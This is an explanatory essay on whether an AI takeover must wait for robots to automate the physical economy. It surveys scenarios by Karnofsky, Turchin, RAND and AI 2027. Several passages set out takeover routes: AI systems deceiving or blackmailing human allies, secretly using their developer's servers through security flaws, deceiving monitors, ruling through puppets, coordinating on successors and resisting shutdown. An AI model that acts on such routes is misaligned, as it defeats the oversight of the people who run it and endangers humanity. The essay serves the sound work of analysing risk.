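# Does an AI takeover require robots to control the economy first, and how fast does automation spread?

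## What takeover means and what AI needs from the physical world

An AI takeover is a hypothetical future in which AI systems gain power over humanity's fate that people cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. Experts disagree sharply about the danger. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work behind modern AI, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the existential threat seriously, while Yann LeCun has called it "preposterously ridiculous" (Adam Bales, *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, 2024).

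Software cannot do physical work by itself. It runs on chips that people manufacture, in buildings that people maintain, on electricity from power stations that people fuel and repair. It is hard to see how an AI could overpower the people who keep it running, and harder to see how it would keep running afterwards. One natural conclusion is that humanity is safe until robots have taken over much of the physical economy. If so, the speed of automation is a rough measure of how long that safety will last.

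Whether that conclusion holds depends on what exactly AI is supposed to be unable to do. Must AI systems control robots and industry before they could:

- (a) kill every human being and go on existing themselves;
- (b) take power that people cannot recover; or
- (c) cause a catastrophe?

These are separate questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one. (c) requires the least, since a system that helped to start a war or an epidemic would not have to outlast the damage. (a) requires the most, because no humans would be left to repair the power lines. Most of the dispute is over (b). Kings ruled the farmers they depended on for food, but it is much less obvious whether AI systems could rule people on similar terms.

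### Disempowerment and extinction

People are disempowered when they lose the ability to steer what happens to them, even if they stay alive. Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, meaning they can get people to do things they otherwise would not do. A basketball coach also has power over the players, but it is legitimate because they agreed to be coached, so they are not disempowered. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build a decent life, with food, shelter and the company of others. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

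The three do not always occur together. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement because humanity has no say in the larger course of events. Extinction would almost certainly bring disenfranchisement, but humanity could also be disenfranchised and survive. On Bales's account, disenfranchisement does make extinction more likely, because it removes the people who care whether humanity continues from important decisions. Question (a) is mainly about extinction and question (b) about disenfranchisement.

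Bales uses "takeover" more narrowly than the definition above, only for cases where AI systems actively seize power. The broader definition also covers a world that automation has made too complex for anyone to control, provided people could not get their power back.

If AI gains power, people don't necessarily lose it. Bales shows that inferring one from the other conflates two meanings of "power". The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns "power-to", the capacity to get things done. Money, factories and computers are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues goals has reason to acquire them. Gaining power-to does not always mean taking it from somebody else. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich and leaves everyone else better off. Only "power-over", the ability to control what others do, necessarily means that someone else loses, and it amounts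 to domination when it is illegitimate.

Bales considers two reasons a system might want to control people. It might want their labour, or it might want to stop them from interfering. Both motives require a middling level of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A system that is too weak cannot control anyone, and one that is strong enough in every respect has little use for human workers and little to fear from them. Bales allows in a footnote that a system might be strong in the respects that let it seize power but weak in others, so that it still benefits from human work. Software that could outmanoeuvre a government but could not replace a burnt-out transformer would fit that description. Because it would need people for physical work, it would have a strong reason to keep them alive and also a reason to control them.

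An AI system might do better to pay humans for their labour. Bales thinks trade could often be safer than force, because force invites retaliation and humans would have AI systems of their own to help them. His argument for domination is most straightforward where force works better than trade, which he does not think is inevitable.

People could also lose out without being controlled, if AI systems took the land, energy and materials that human life depends on. Whether the systems would do this depends largely on their goals. A program that must make as much money as possible, forever, might always have a use for more resources, while one that only has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute would not need vast amounts. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such unlimited goals.

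Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems acquire a great deal of power and works out what would follow. He concludes that AI could disempower people in several ways, but that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative. He does not address how AI systems would acquire this power or what machinery they would need.

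### Self-sufficient AI and its supply chain

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed a milestone to replace the often misused term "artificial general intelligence". Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes it as a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself without limit even if all humans died overnight.

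Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to maintain and eventually replace everything they run on. To multiply, they might begin by making their own code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but those savings would run out and they would have to build more hardware. Over longer periods they would face exhausted mines, pollution from their own industry and occasional geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks all this would take science well beyond what humans know today.

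The AI production chain is everything needed to make and run AI. Miners dig high-purity quartz, which manufacturers use to make silicon wafers. Chip factories, or "fabs", etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines built by other specialised firms. Construction crews build data centres to hold the finished chips, utilities build and run the power plants that supply them, and repair crews maintain all of it. It is hard to say where the chain ends because, as the moderator Clara Collier observed in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, chips and energy are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Lee gave the examples that someone has to be at the mine in Chile and someone has to climb the telephone pole to replace the fibre-optic cable. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people.

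Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI system could run every part of the chain if given the robots and authority, but people still build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the system might not be able to produce the necessary robots before the grid failed. Planned Obsolescence counts this dependence on deployment as a strength of the definition. Cotra expects that once AI can handle its own production, AI companies, fabs and equipment makers will race to let it do so. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She points out that disagreement about this is important.

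The definition also bears directly on question (a), because AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. Cotra does not extend this point to (b). She finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. She prefers to forecast self-sufficiency partly because she finds "takeover" confusing to forecast, since people disagree about what would count.

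In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra offers a scale for the stages short of self-sufficiency, which compares how much output a sector of the economy would lose without its people and without its machines. In every major sector today, she writes, removing all the humans would cut output by 100%. Farm machinery has multiplied harvests many times over, but it produces nothing without people to operate it. "Adequacy" is the point at which machines alone could produce something, however slowly and badly. At "parity", losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, because they get in the way, as they now do in chess. By the time AI production reached supremacy, AI would be well past self-sufficiency, and Cotra thinks a takeover would then be trivial for AI systems that pursued one. The argument over (b) therefore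 concerns the earlier part of the scale, where machines still need people.

Forecasts of when AI could become self-sufficient vary widely. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree less about software. By Cotra's account, Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He doubts that it would have enough bodies. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to go from one working machine to a great many in use.

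### Capability, adoption and diffusion

A capability is something that a system can do. Adoption is a decision by a firm, household or government to use it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through many such decisions. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) describes it as the process by which individuals and firms in an economy adopt a new technology or replace an old one with it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy over decades, divide the path into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a Jotwell review of their work, creating a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on top of it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool en masse is diffusion. Each stage needs to be measured differently. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan matches benchmarks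 to invention, "uplift studies", which test how much a product helps its users, to innovation, and surveys and economic indicators to diffusion. A high benchmark score is evidence about the model, but it provides very little evidence of how many law firms or factories have changed the way they work.

Hall argues that people put off adopting technology that works because they are usually choosing between adopting now and adopting later, rather than whether to adopt at all. The benefits of a new technology arrive gradually over its life, while much of the money and time it takes, including time spent learning to use it, is spent at the start and cannot be recovered. When the benefits are uncertain, it makes sense to wait. A factory owner who suspects that next year's robot will be cheaper and break down less often has a good reason not to buy this year's. The old technology may also improve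 in the meantime, as sailing ships did when they faced competition in the nineteenth century. And the new technology may need adapting to local conditions before it is useful. Hall cites a study by the economist Zvi Griliches, who found that hybrid corn caught on at different times in different parts of the American Midwest, partly because suppliers had to develop seed for each area.

Together, many such decisions often produce an S-shaped curve. Adoption starts slowly, accelerates, then slows as fewer non-adopters remain. Dearing, in *Diffusion of innovations*, attributes the shape to informal opinion leaders, whose example others follow once the leaders adopt something. The standard mathematical version is the logistic curve, in which the rate of new adoption is proportional to F × (1 − F), where F is the share of potential users who have adopted. The rate is low when there are few users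 to learn from, highest when half have adopted, and low again when few people are left to persuade.

The early part of the adoption curve is hard to read because a fast-spreading technology and a slow one can have the same small share and differ only in growth rate. Suppose a technology has a 1% share and its ratio of adopters to non-adopters doubles every year. It will take between six and seven years to reach 50%, and the same again to reach 99%. If the ratio doubles only every five years, reaching 50% will take about thirty-three years.

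Adoption follows the curve "frequently, though not invariably", according to *Innovation diffusion in heterogeneous populations*. The curve also describes how many users have a technology, not how much they use it. A warehouse with one robot and a warehouse with a thousand each count as one adopter. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that technologies did not spread in a logistic way when measured by intensity of use. Intensity is the measure that matters for whether AI could do without people, since every mine in the world could own one robot and still depend on human workers.

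### Four positions

Slow automation protects people only if AI needs automation before it can take over, and the main positions in the debate disagree about whether it does. On the robots-first view, AI systems cannot hold power while people can still cut the electricity or stop doing repairs, so takeover has to wait for automation. Others think AI could take power earlier, through people and machines that already exist. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (Cold Takes) that AI systems with only roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and command more resources, and would have the advantage if they coordinated against us.

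New technology might also make the industrial base unnecessary. In her debate with Lee, Cotra imagined highly intelligent systems in a data centre directing laboratory work until it produced tiny, semi-biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought this might take decades. Finally, control might pass to AI without any conquest. *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarises Jan Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument that as the economy, the state and culture come to rely less on human participation, they may drift away from human interests. Fenwick (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment*, adds that this could happen even if nobody built an AI system that schemed for power, and that it might itself be an existential catastrophe.

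| Must AI control robots and industry before it could… | (a) kill everyone and survive? | (b) take power that people cannot recover? | (c) cause a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and industry come first | Yes | Yes; until then people can withdraw their labour and electricity | No |
| AI takes power first, through people and existing machines | Yes, but it could build the industry after taking power | No | No |
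| New technology replaces the industrial base | No, though it would need laboratories and helpers to begin with | No | No |
| Control passes through ordinary automation | Yes, though extinction is not the main concern | There is no seizure to prepare for; people hand over control as they automate | No; the loss of control may itself be the catastrophe |

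## The case that AI must control robots and industry first

The robots-first view rests on an argument from dependence, which has four steps:

1. AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs.
2. People supply all three.
3. If AI systems killed those people, or lost their cooperation, the systems would stop running.
4. So AI systems that want to last must first replace those people with machines.

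Nobody disputes step 1, but the three needs are not equally urgent. Electricity is the most urgent, because a data centre that loses its power supply stops once the backup runs out, whereas installed chips can work for years before they need replacing. Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, pointed out in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (2023) that AI, unlike humans, needs a constant supply of electricity. He added that a system confined to a few data centres would be vulnerable to airstrikes, sabotage, kill-switch codes and power cuts.

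Step 2 is true today. Timothy B. Lee relied on it in a 2023 essay explaining why he doubted that AI would soon take over the world. He wrote that few if any robots were agile enough to mend overhead power lines or buried cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. But step 2 will become false if people build enough machines that can do these jobs, so any safety it gives is temporary. Cotra and Lee agree about that but disagree about how long the change will take.

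Step 3 is harder to assess because it covers two different events. In one of them, the people die, the grid fails and the AI systems go down with it. Some writers who expect an early takeover reply that AI could recover with one chip connected to a solar panel and one remotely operated robot, provided the robot could build more robots and scavenge chips and panels from whatever people left behind. An AI system might prepare many such outposts in advance. If these writers are right, AI could kill everyone before it controls industry, as long as it had a robot good enough to start rebuilding industry afterwards.

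That robot would have to do the work of miners, electricians and machinists, using only the spare parts it could find, and finish before its own joints wore out. No such robot exists, and Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that today's AI systems clearly lack the abilities they would need to survive without people. She allows that future systems might find some creative way to keep the power on. Turchin thinks the robots and their factories would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. Estimates of the minimum therefore range from a single robot to an economy of that size, and nobody has calculated where in that range it lies.

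In the other event, the people live but stop cooperating. Here AI does depend on people, but that protects them only if they use it. Engineers at a power station can cut off a hostile AI system if they know it is hostile, agree on what to do and are free to do it. A system that hid its aims, paid good wages or threatened anyone who walked out might never face a strike. Conquered populations have often kept working for their conquerors. Whether AI would "lose" the people it tried to rule is most of question (b), so it cannot be assumed in step 3.

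### Intelligence and resources

Lee wrote his essay in reply to "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people and overpowers them soon afterwards. He accepted that intelligence would help anyone who wanted to rule the world. But ruling it also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI system would start with none of these.

People who find takeover plausible sometimes cite the European conquest of North America as a case of superior intelligence winning, but the Europeans were not inherently more intelligent than the people they conquered. They brought diseases, as well as cannons and muskets made by an established industry. If they had landed without any modern tools, they might have needed decades to produce a gun. The comparison still gives some cause for concern, because an AI system would arrive in a world already full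 of guns. It would have to get the people who hold them to cooperate.

Lee made his most detailed argument in the discussion that followed the essay, in response to Karnofsky's claim in Cold Takes that AI systems without bodies could build up enough military equipment to defeat humanity. Lee argued that even an AI system with a trillion dollars and the ability to do the work of a million people could not just hire a workforce and start making killer robots. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The workers would need scarce skills, and some of them would realise what they were making and tell the government.

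On a remote Pacific island, the AI system would have to build a port and an airport before it could start on the factory, it would struggle even more to recruit workers, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could produce a lot of small arms, but a global war also requires heavy equipment too large for them. Lee concluded that any non-state actor that tried to build a first-rate military, superintelligent or not, would be noticed and stopped long before it threatened the world.

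He admitted that a superintelligent system might think of something he could not. His argument is still strong against a rogue system that behaves like a private company or a criminal gang. The obstacles he lists are mostly things that governments do, such as issuing permits, investigating tip-offs and watching shipping. They would hinder an AI system much less if it had a government on its side.

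### Would anyone notice a robot build-up?

Turchin's scenario, which begins with a government, describes how AI could kill everyone in a world where neither vastly superhuman intelligence nor nanotechnology (microscopic machines that copy themselves) is possible. Many people think both are improbable, and he believes this explains much of the scepticism about AI risk. Without nanotechnology, AI would have to use conventional robots, but other people would see them and attack before the build-up was complete. If the AI system then failed to kill everyone at once, the survivors would have time to retaliate.

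Turchin's answer has three stages. AI first takes power in one country, perhaps by advising a politician who wins an election, running an electronic government system or staging a coup. It rules through human puppets and keeps its role secret, because nobody would welcome an AI takeover. Turchin doubts that it could start by seizing nuclear weapons, because the people in charge of them are cautious and worry about hacking. He also doubts that it could take every country at once, because a method that works on a dictatorship may not work on a democracy.

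Next, the captured country would build robots, which would build more robots. Some would probably be humanoid so that they could operate machinery designed for people. Much of the construction would be underground. Turchin thinks chip factories would be the main difficulty and that the whole stage might take about a year. The AI system would attack the rest of the world only after this stage, using several kinds of weapon together.

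The second stage is the weak point, as Turchin acknowledges. The country is most vulnerable to attack while it is building, and he concedes that an economy on this scale could be difficult to hide. He gives no calculation for the one-year estimate. His requirements also conflict, because robots that must do more without people need more mines, power stations and factories, which gives foreign governments more to see.

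Other governments might notice the build-up but not attack, because by then the AI system would control any nuclear weapons the country had, making a strike very dangerous. They might also see no reason to attack, since a country filling its factories with robots looks much like one whose economy is doing well. Turchin mentions in passing a world in which every household already owns a robot. Nobody would need to hide those robots, since people would have bought them. Visibility is therefore a strong objection to a secret robot army but a very weak one to a robot workforce that people wanted.

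Lee also finds it entirely plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He would keep AI away from weapons and other key infrastructure rather than try to prevent anyone from creating a hostile system. He admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to keep AI out of these areas.

Requiring people to keep doing the physical work could mean giving up much of what society might have gained from robots. One reader of Lee's essay suggested a compromise in which repair robots would take orders only from an operator on site, who might supervise up to ten of them. Another replied that the rule would have to hold worldwide, and that inspectors cannot easily tell whether a robot is secretly connected to the internet. A ban on robots with hands as capable as a person's would be easier to enforce, because hands are easier to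 inspect, but it would give up more of the benefits. Either restriction would protect people only as long as they chose to keep it in place.

In Turchin's sequence, AI gains political power over a country before it has robots, although his title suggests that he is firmly on the robots-first side. He concludes that, without robots, AI could kill everybody and itself, or could become the world's sole ruling power by enslaving people instead of killing them. In his view, AI needs robots only to rule a world without humans.

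### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined in more detail how AI might kill everyone. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published their study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered whether AI could kill every human being, without asking whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

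They studied three scenarios:

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone.
- **Pandemics.** The team could not tell whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Some communities would cut themselves off, and AI would have to find and kill them by other means.
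- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make the Earth uninhabitable. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team calls this "a true extinction threat" that might falsify their hypothesis, but finds it unclear what part AI would play.

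The team concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of these scenarios unless someone deliberately tried to cause it, and that even a deliberate attempt would face significant constraints. An AI system would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, access to key computer-controlled machinery, the ability to get people's help and avoid detection through persuasion or deception, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer wrote that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. He still thought it plausible that someone could create a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

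The most important requirement for the robots-first view is that AI can run without human maintainers. In the argument from dependence, AI has to replace people because it wants to last, but in the RAND scenarios it has to keep running after most people have died so that it can kill the rest. The RAND team considered an AI system that used drones to spread disease. They wrote that once enough people had died, the infrastructure it relied on "would almost certainly shut down", leaving isolated survivors alive. The requirement therefore applies even to a system that does not care about its own survival.

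The need to survive without human maintainers does not restrain every method, however. Gases that stay in the air for centuries keep heating the planet even if the system that released them stops running. The Sociable lists large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the intent to cause extinction as the minimum requirements for the heating scenario. Survival without maintainers appears only in the general list. Heating the planet is also the scenario that needs the most industry. Vermeer puts the amount of gas at a few hundred megatons, which is less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year but still a very large industrial output. AI might get the gas from factories that people run, if nobody worked out what it was for.

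The other three requirements do not call for robots either. In the pandemic scenario, the team accepted that an AI system could act in the physical world with help from either people or generally capable robots. Persuasion requires people to persuade. Robots become necessary towards the end of the killing, when too few people are left to keep the power on.

Cotra's narrower claim, that AI must be self-sufficient before it kills every last person, fits these findings well, and together they come close to settling question (a). To survive after killing everyone, AI systems must have machines that can keep them running, or at least rebuild what they need in time. This does not protect everyone until AI has such machines. If AI depends on tens of millions of people, as Cotra guesses, it does not directly depend on roughly 99% of people. Many of them grow food for the workers, treat them when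 they are ill or teach their children, so AI could not kill them all without consequences, but this protects them much less than if AI needed everyone. AI also would not have to build the machines by itself. Cotra thinks it might manipulate or coerce people into building them, possibly in secret.

### Control without killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, thought RAND had asked the wrong question. It argued that people who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, after which the country surrendered. An AI system that had gained control this way could cause human extinction later, by any method and as slowly as it liked. The Observatory concluded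 that taking control requires much less capability than killing everyone directly.

It also complained that RAND had given no reason why a future AI system should limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and heating. Three researchers cannot list every plan that something far more intelligent might devise. This is a fair criticism of the study's coverage, but it weakens the point about maintainers less. Any method that takes time and leaves survivors, including one nobody has thought of yet, will run into the same problem when the power fails.

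The criticism about control is more serious for the robots-first view than for RAND. RAND's team chose to study extinction, and RAND treats loss of control as a separate problem. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus about which AI capabilities could lead to it. Concluding from the extinction study that AI cannot take power without robots goes beyond what the study tested.

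The Dutch surrender shows that a conqueror may need to kill very few people, but not that it can do without soldiers. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands when the bombs fell on Rotterdam, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their towns. An AI system would need something to take the army's place. If only robots could do that, the robots-first view would be right about question (b). But the robots could come later if people could do it, because the AI system had hired them, deceived them or gained command of them through a government.

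An occupation after such a surrender would not need robots either, since an occupier can leave local engineers running the power stations. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI could rule while people did its physical work, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. She does think an AI system trying to take over this year would have to try to become less reliant on humans, and that people could watch for signs of that.

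So the argument from dependence does not settle (b). It shows that an AI ruler would have a weakness as long as people did its physical work, and good reason to remove that weakness, but not that people could exploit it in time.

### AI systems that would not survive their own attack

Step 4 applies only to AI systems that aim to keep running. A system might not have that aim if, for example, its goal will be complete by next week. A system that does have it might still misjudge what it needs. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, there are a lot of robots, and nobody is sure how replaceable the few remaining human workers are. A system that acted during that period could wrongly conclude that it was self-sufficient. It would eventually shut down, but only after it had killed people.

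RAND researchers who studied loss of control list self-preservation and autonomous replication among the warning signs that others have identified in advanced models. A system that tries to preserve itself is dangerous because it may resist being shut down. But its dependence on people would also restrain it, since it has something to lose if the grid fails. If developers removed the drive for self-preservation, their systems would be easier to shut down, but this restraint would be weaker.

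Question (c) does not depend on any of this, because an AI system can cause a catastrophe without surviving it or having goals of its own. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides expert fears into two broad paths, in which people either lose control of AI or use very powerful AI as a weapon. On the second path, the attacker is a person who already has hands, a laboratory or an army, so the AI does not need to replace anyone. Even Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which dismisses extinction by rogue AI as hypothetical, accepts that the misuse of less advanced systems could cause "massive death".

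## The case that AI could take power first, using people and existing machines

An AI system without robots would need people to rent buildings, guard servers and keep the electricity on, and the people able to stop this would have to let it happen. Writers who think AI could take power early expect it to get this help with money, persuasion and threats, and to use existing machines. They expect it to build its own factories later, once nobody could safely attack it.

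### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky's 2022 essay in Cold Takes sets out the argument step by step. He asked readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people kept building AI systems that worked together to overthrow humanity. He asked only whether the systems could defeat humanity, in the sense that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. He left why the systems would try for later essays.

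Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concentrated on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any person, which might invent weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky tried to show that the danger remains without superintelligence. His AI systems have no bodies and can do only what a skilled person could do working remotely from a computer, but they have the advantage of being very numerous.

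This follows from the fact that an AI system costs far more to create than to run. Researchers measure computing work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives the running time that the same amount of computing would buy:

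10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

Whoever trained the system could therefore run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy more hardware by trading shares or inventing things. They could also find ways to run on less hardware. Karnofsky thought the number of copies might quickly reach billions.

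Karnofsky took the figures from an earlier report by Cotra and adjusted them for a world in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in her central estimate. With her central estimate and the same training run, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using her central assumptions throughout would raise his total, because human-level AI would then arrive later and take more computing to train. He also simplifies by treating the AI as a single system from one enormous training run.

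There are good reasons to doubt that 300 million copies of an AI would transform the economy at once. Someone would have to decide what each copy should do, in what order, and who should check the results. Software companies and some kinds of research could perhaps absorb them, but new drugs need clinical trials and new machines need prototypes, and extra researchers cannot make a two-year trial finish in a week. Rivals might also have similar systems within a year or two, before the first owner had turned many of its ideas into products. These obstacles matter less for a takeover, which might need only a small fraction of the copies to plan and earn money.

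### A base safe from shutdown

Karnofsky accepted that if it became obvious that AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers were. He argued that the systems would therefore need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers, do research and eventually build factories without interference. Until they had one, they would mostly behave themselves, much as rebels avoid attacking a government until they see a real chance of winning.

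He describes three main ways to get a headquarters:

- AI systems could recruit human allies by deceiving them, blackmailing them or sincerely promising to treat them well once AI was in charge. The allies would follow AI's instructions for making money and use the proceeds to rent servers and buy land. Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might see only a firm that ran trading software.
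- They could exploit security flaws at the company that ran them. The company would see evidence of AI systems hard at work on its behalf, while they were really using its servers for their own plans.
- If they already operated large numbers of military drones, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

Factories would come later. The AI systems would expand their headquarters as they earned money and bought more computers. They would also develop weapons until people hesitated to attack them, as people hesitate to attack many small countries today. Outsiders might know that the systems wanted autonomy and had done some unethical things, but not how serious the threat was. The systems could also work with people, some of them unwitting, to manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

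Lee's objections about permits, tip-offs and suspicious deliveries apply mainly to the factories. Many ordinary firms rent servers and trade shares, and neither activity requires a port or a planning inspection. But a rented data centre is safe only while nobody knows its purpose. If it is discovered, the landlord can end the lease, the electricity company can cut the supply, and the police can enter. Karnofsky's scenario requires the headquarters to go from being hidden to being able to survive discovery, and he explains this step least. He calls this part of the essay speculative, but suggests that AI systems could spread across many sites, so that finding one would not be enough.

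A government might provide this protection. If rival states believed that AI would determine which of them dominated the world, they might move their research to secret, fortified sites with their own power stations. AI systems at such a site would already have much of what Karnofsky's headquarters is meant to provide, although people would still control physical access and the power supply.

Building fewer AI systems would not necessarily help. If people restricted human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be available to anyone who could rent them. Karnofsky, quoting the researcher Carl Shulman, describes this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped system could make a few copies of itself, recruit a few allies and rent more servers, and from outside this might look like some people running a financial business.

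The argument is weakest if AI systems do not side with each other. Companies and governments would all have AI, and one company's system might help to stop another's. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power would not help if the systems collectively had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate. That is true, but he assumed from the start that they would coordinate and has not shown how likely that is.

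### Political trust before robots

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, gives dates for a similar course of events. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about fifty times human speed. That is equivalent to 15 million people, a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure.

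In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, since the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of following OpenBrain's rules. In the "race" ending, where nobody slows down, the AI systems gain power in this order:

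| When | What AI gains | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Agent-5 is becoming a trusted adviser to senior officials, members of Congress and military leaders | Nearly all physical work |
| 2028 | AI plans new industrial zones in the US and China, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year | Build the factories, following AI's instructions through phones and smart glasses |
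| 2029 | The American and Chinese systems secretly agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both | Supply a few niche goods; most other jobs are a charade |
| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors | Nothing |

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future, even though there is no robot economy yet. Agent-5, the scenario's AI, could plausibly launch a coup, but it decides against one because people could probably still "pull the plug". AI still depends on people physically, which is the point robots-first writers emphasise. But the officials who could order a shutdown don't, because they rely on Agent-5's advice and are more worried about China.

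By the time the officials might change their minds, robots have ended the AI's dependence on people. AI 2027 explains in a short summary that getting people to build the robots is not very difficult, because they wanted to do it anyway. AI has captured the government enough that a shutdown is very unlikely. The scenario therefore agrees with the robots-first view about (a), since Consensus-1 waits for robots before it kills everyone, but disagrees about (b).

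Kokotajlo and his co-authors think their scenario would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they deliberately avoid claiming that AI could talk anyone into anything. Lobbyists do best when they ask for something their listeners already want. Agent-5 mostly asks for more responsibility, which people desperate to win a race already want to give it.

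But the AI's success in this story depends on ordinary politics, which could have gone against it. If one committee member had voted differently, there would have been no majority for continuing. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote a second ending that branches off at the same vote and leaves people in control. They are not attached to the details, and compare guessing a superhuman system's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenario helps show that AI could take power before robots control the economy, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely that is.

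*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 essay, also describes AI taking power before robots spread, but its scenario starts with the AI companies. An AI adviser that nobody fully understands gains control of the company running it, then secretly installs copies of itself in rival companies' best systems. It then persuades one of the companies to build useful robots, which spread through the economy because they are profitable. The title refers to Stuxnet, malicious software that gave false information to technicians at an Iranian nuclear plant. In the essay's scenario, AI deceives its human monitors in the same way.

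In both the essay and the robots-first view, AI would have to automate the economy before it killed everyone, and this would be the hard part. In the comments on the essay, one reader pointed out that AI systems could automate only what they needed, such as computers, mining, transport and weapons, and ignore films, medicine and food production. Another reader objected that AI could never kill everyone if people kept control of the dangerous machines. This is close to Lee's position, but people would be tempted to give up that control if machines with more freedom earned more money or won more battles.

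### Human defences would improve too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet even in the scenario's pessimistic ending, medicine can cure cancer and perhaps ageing by 2029, so he reasons that the world should also be much better at stopping a plague.

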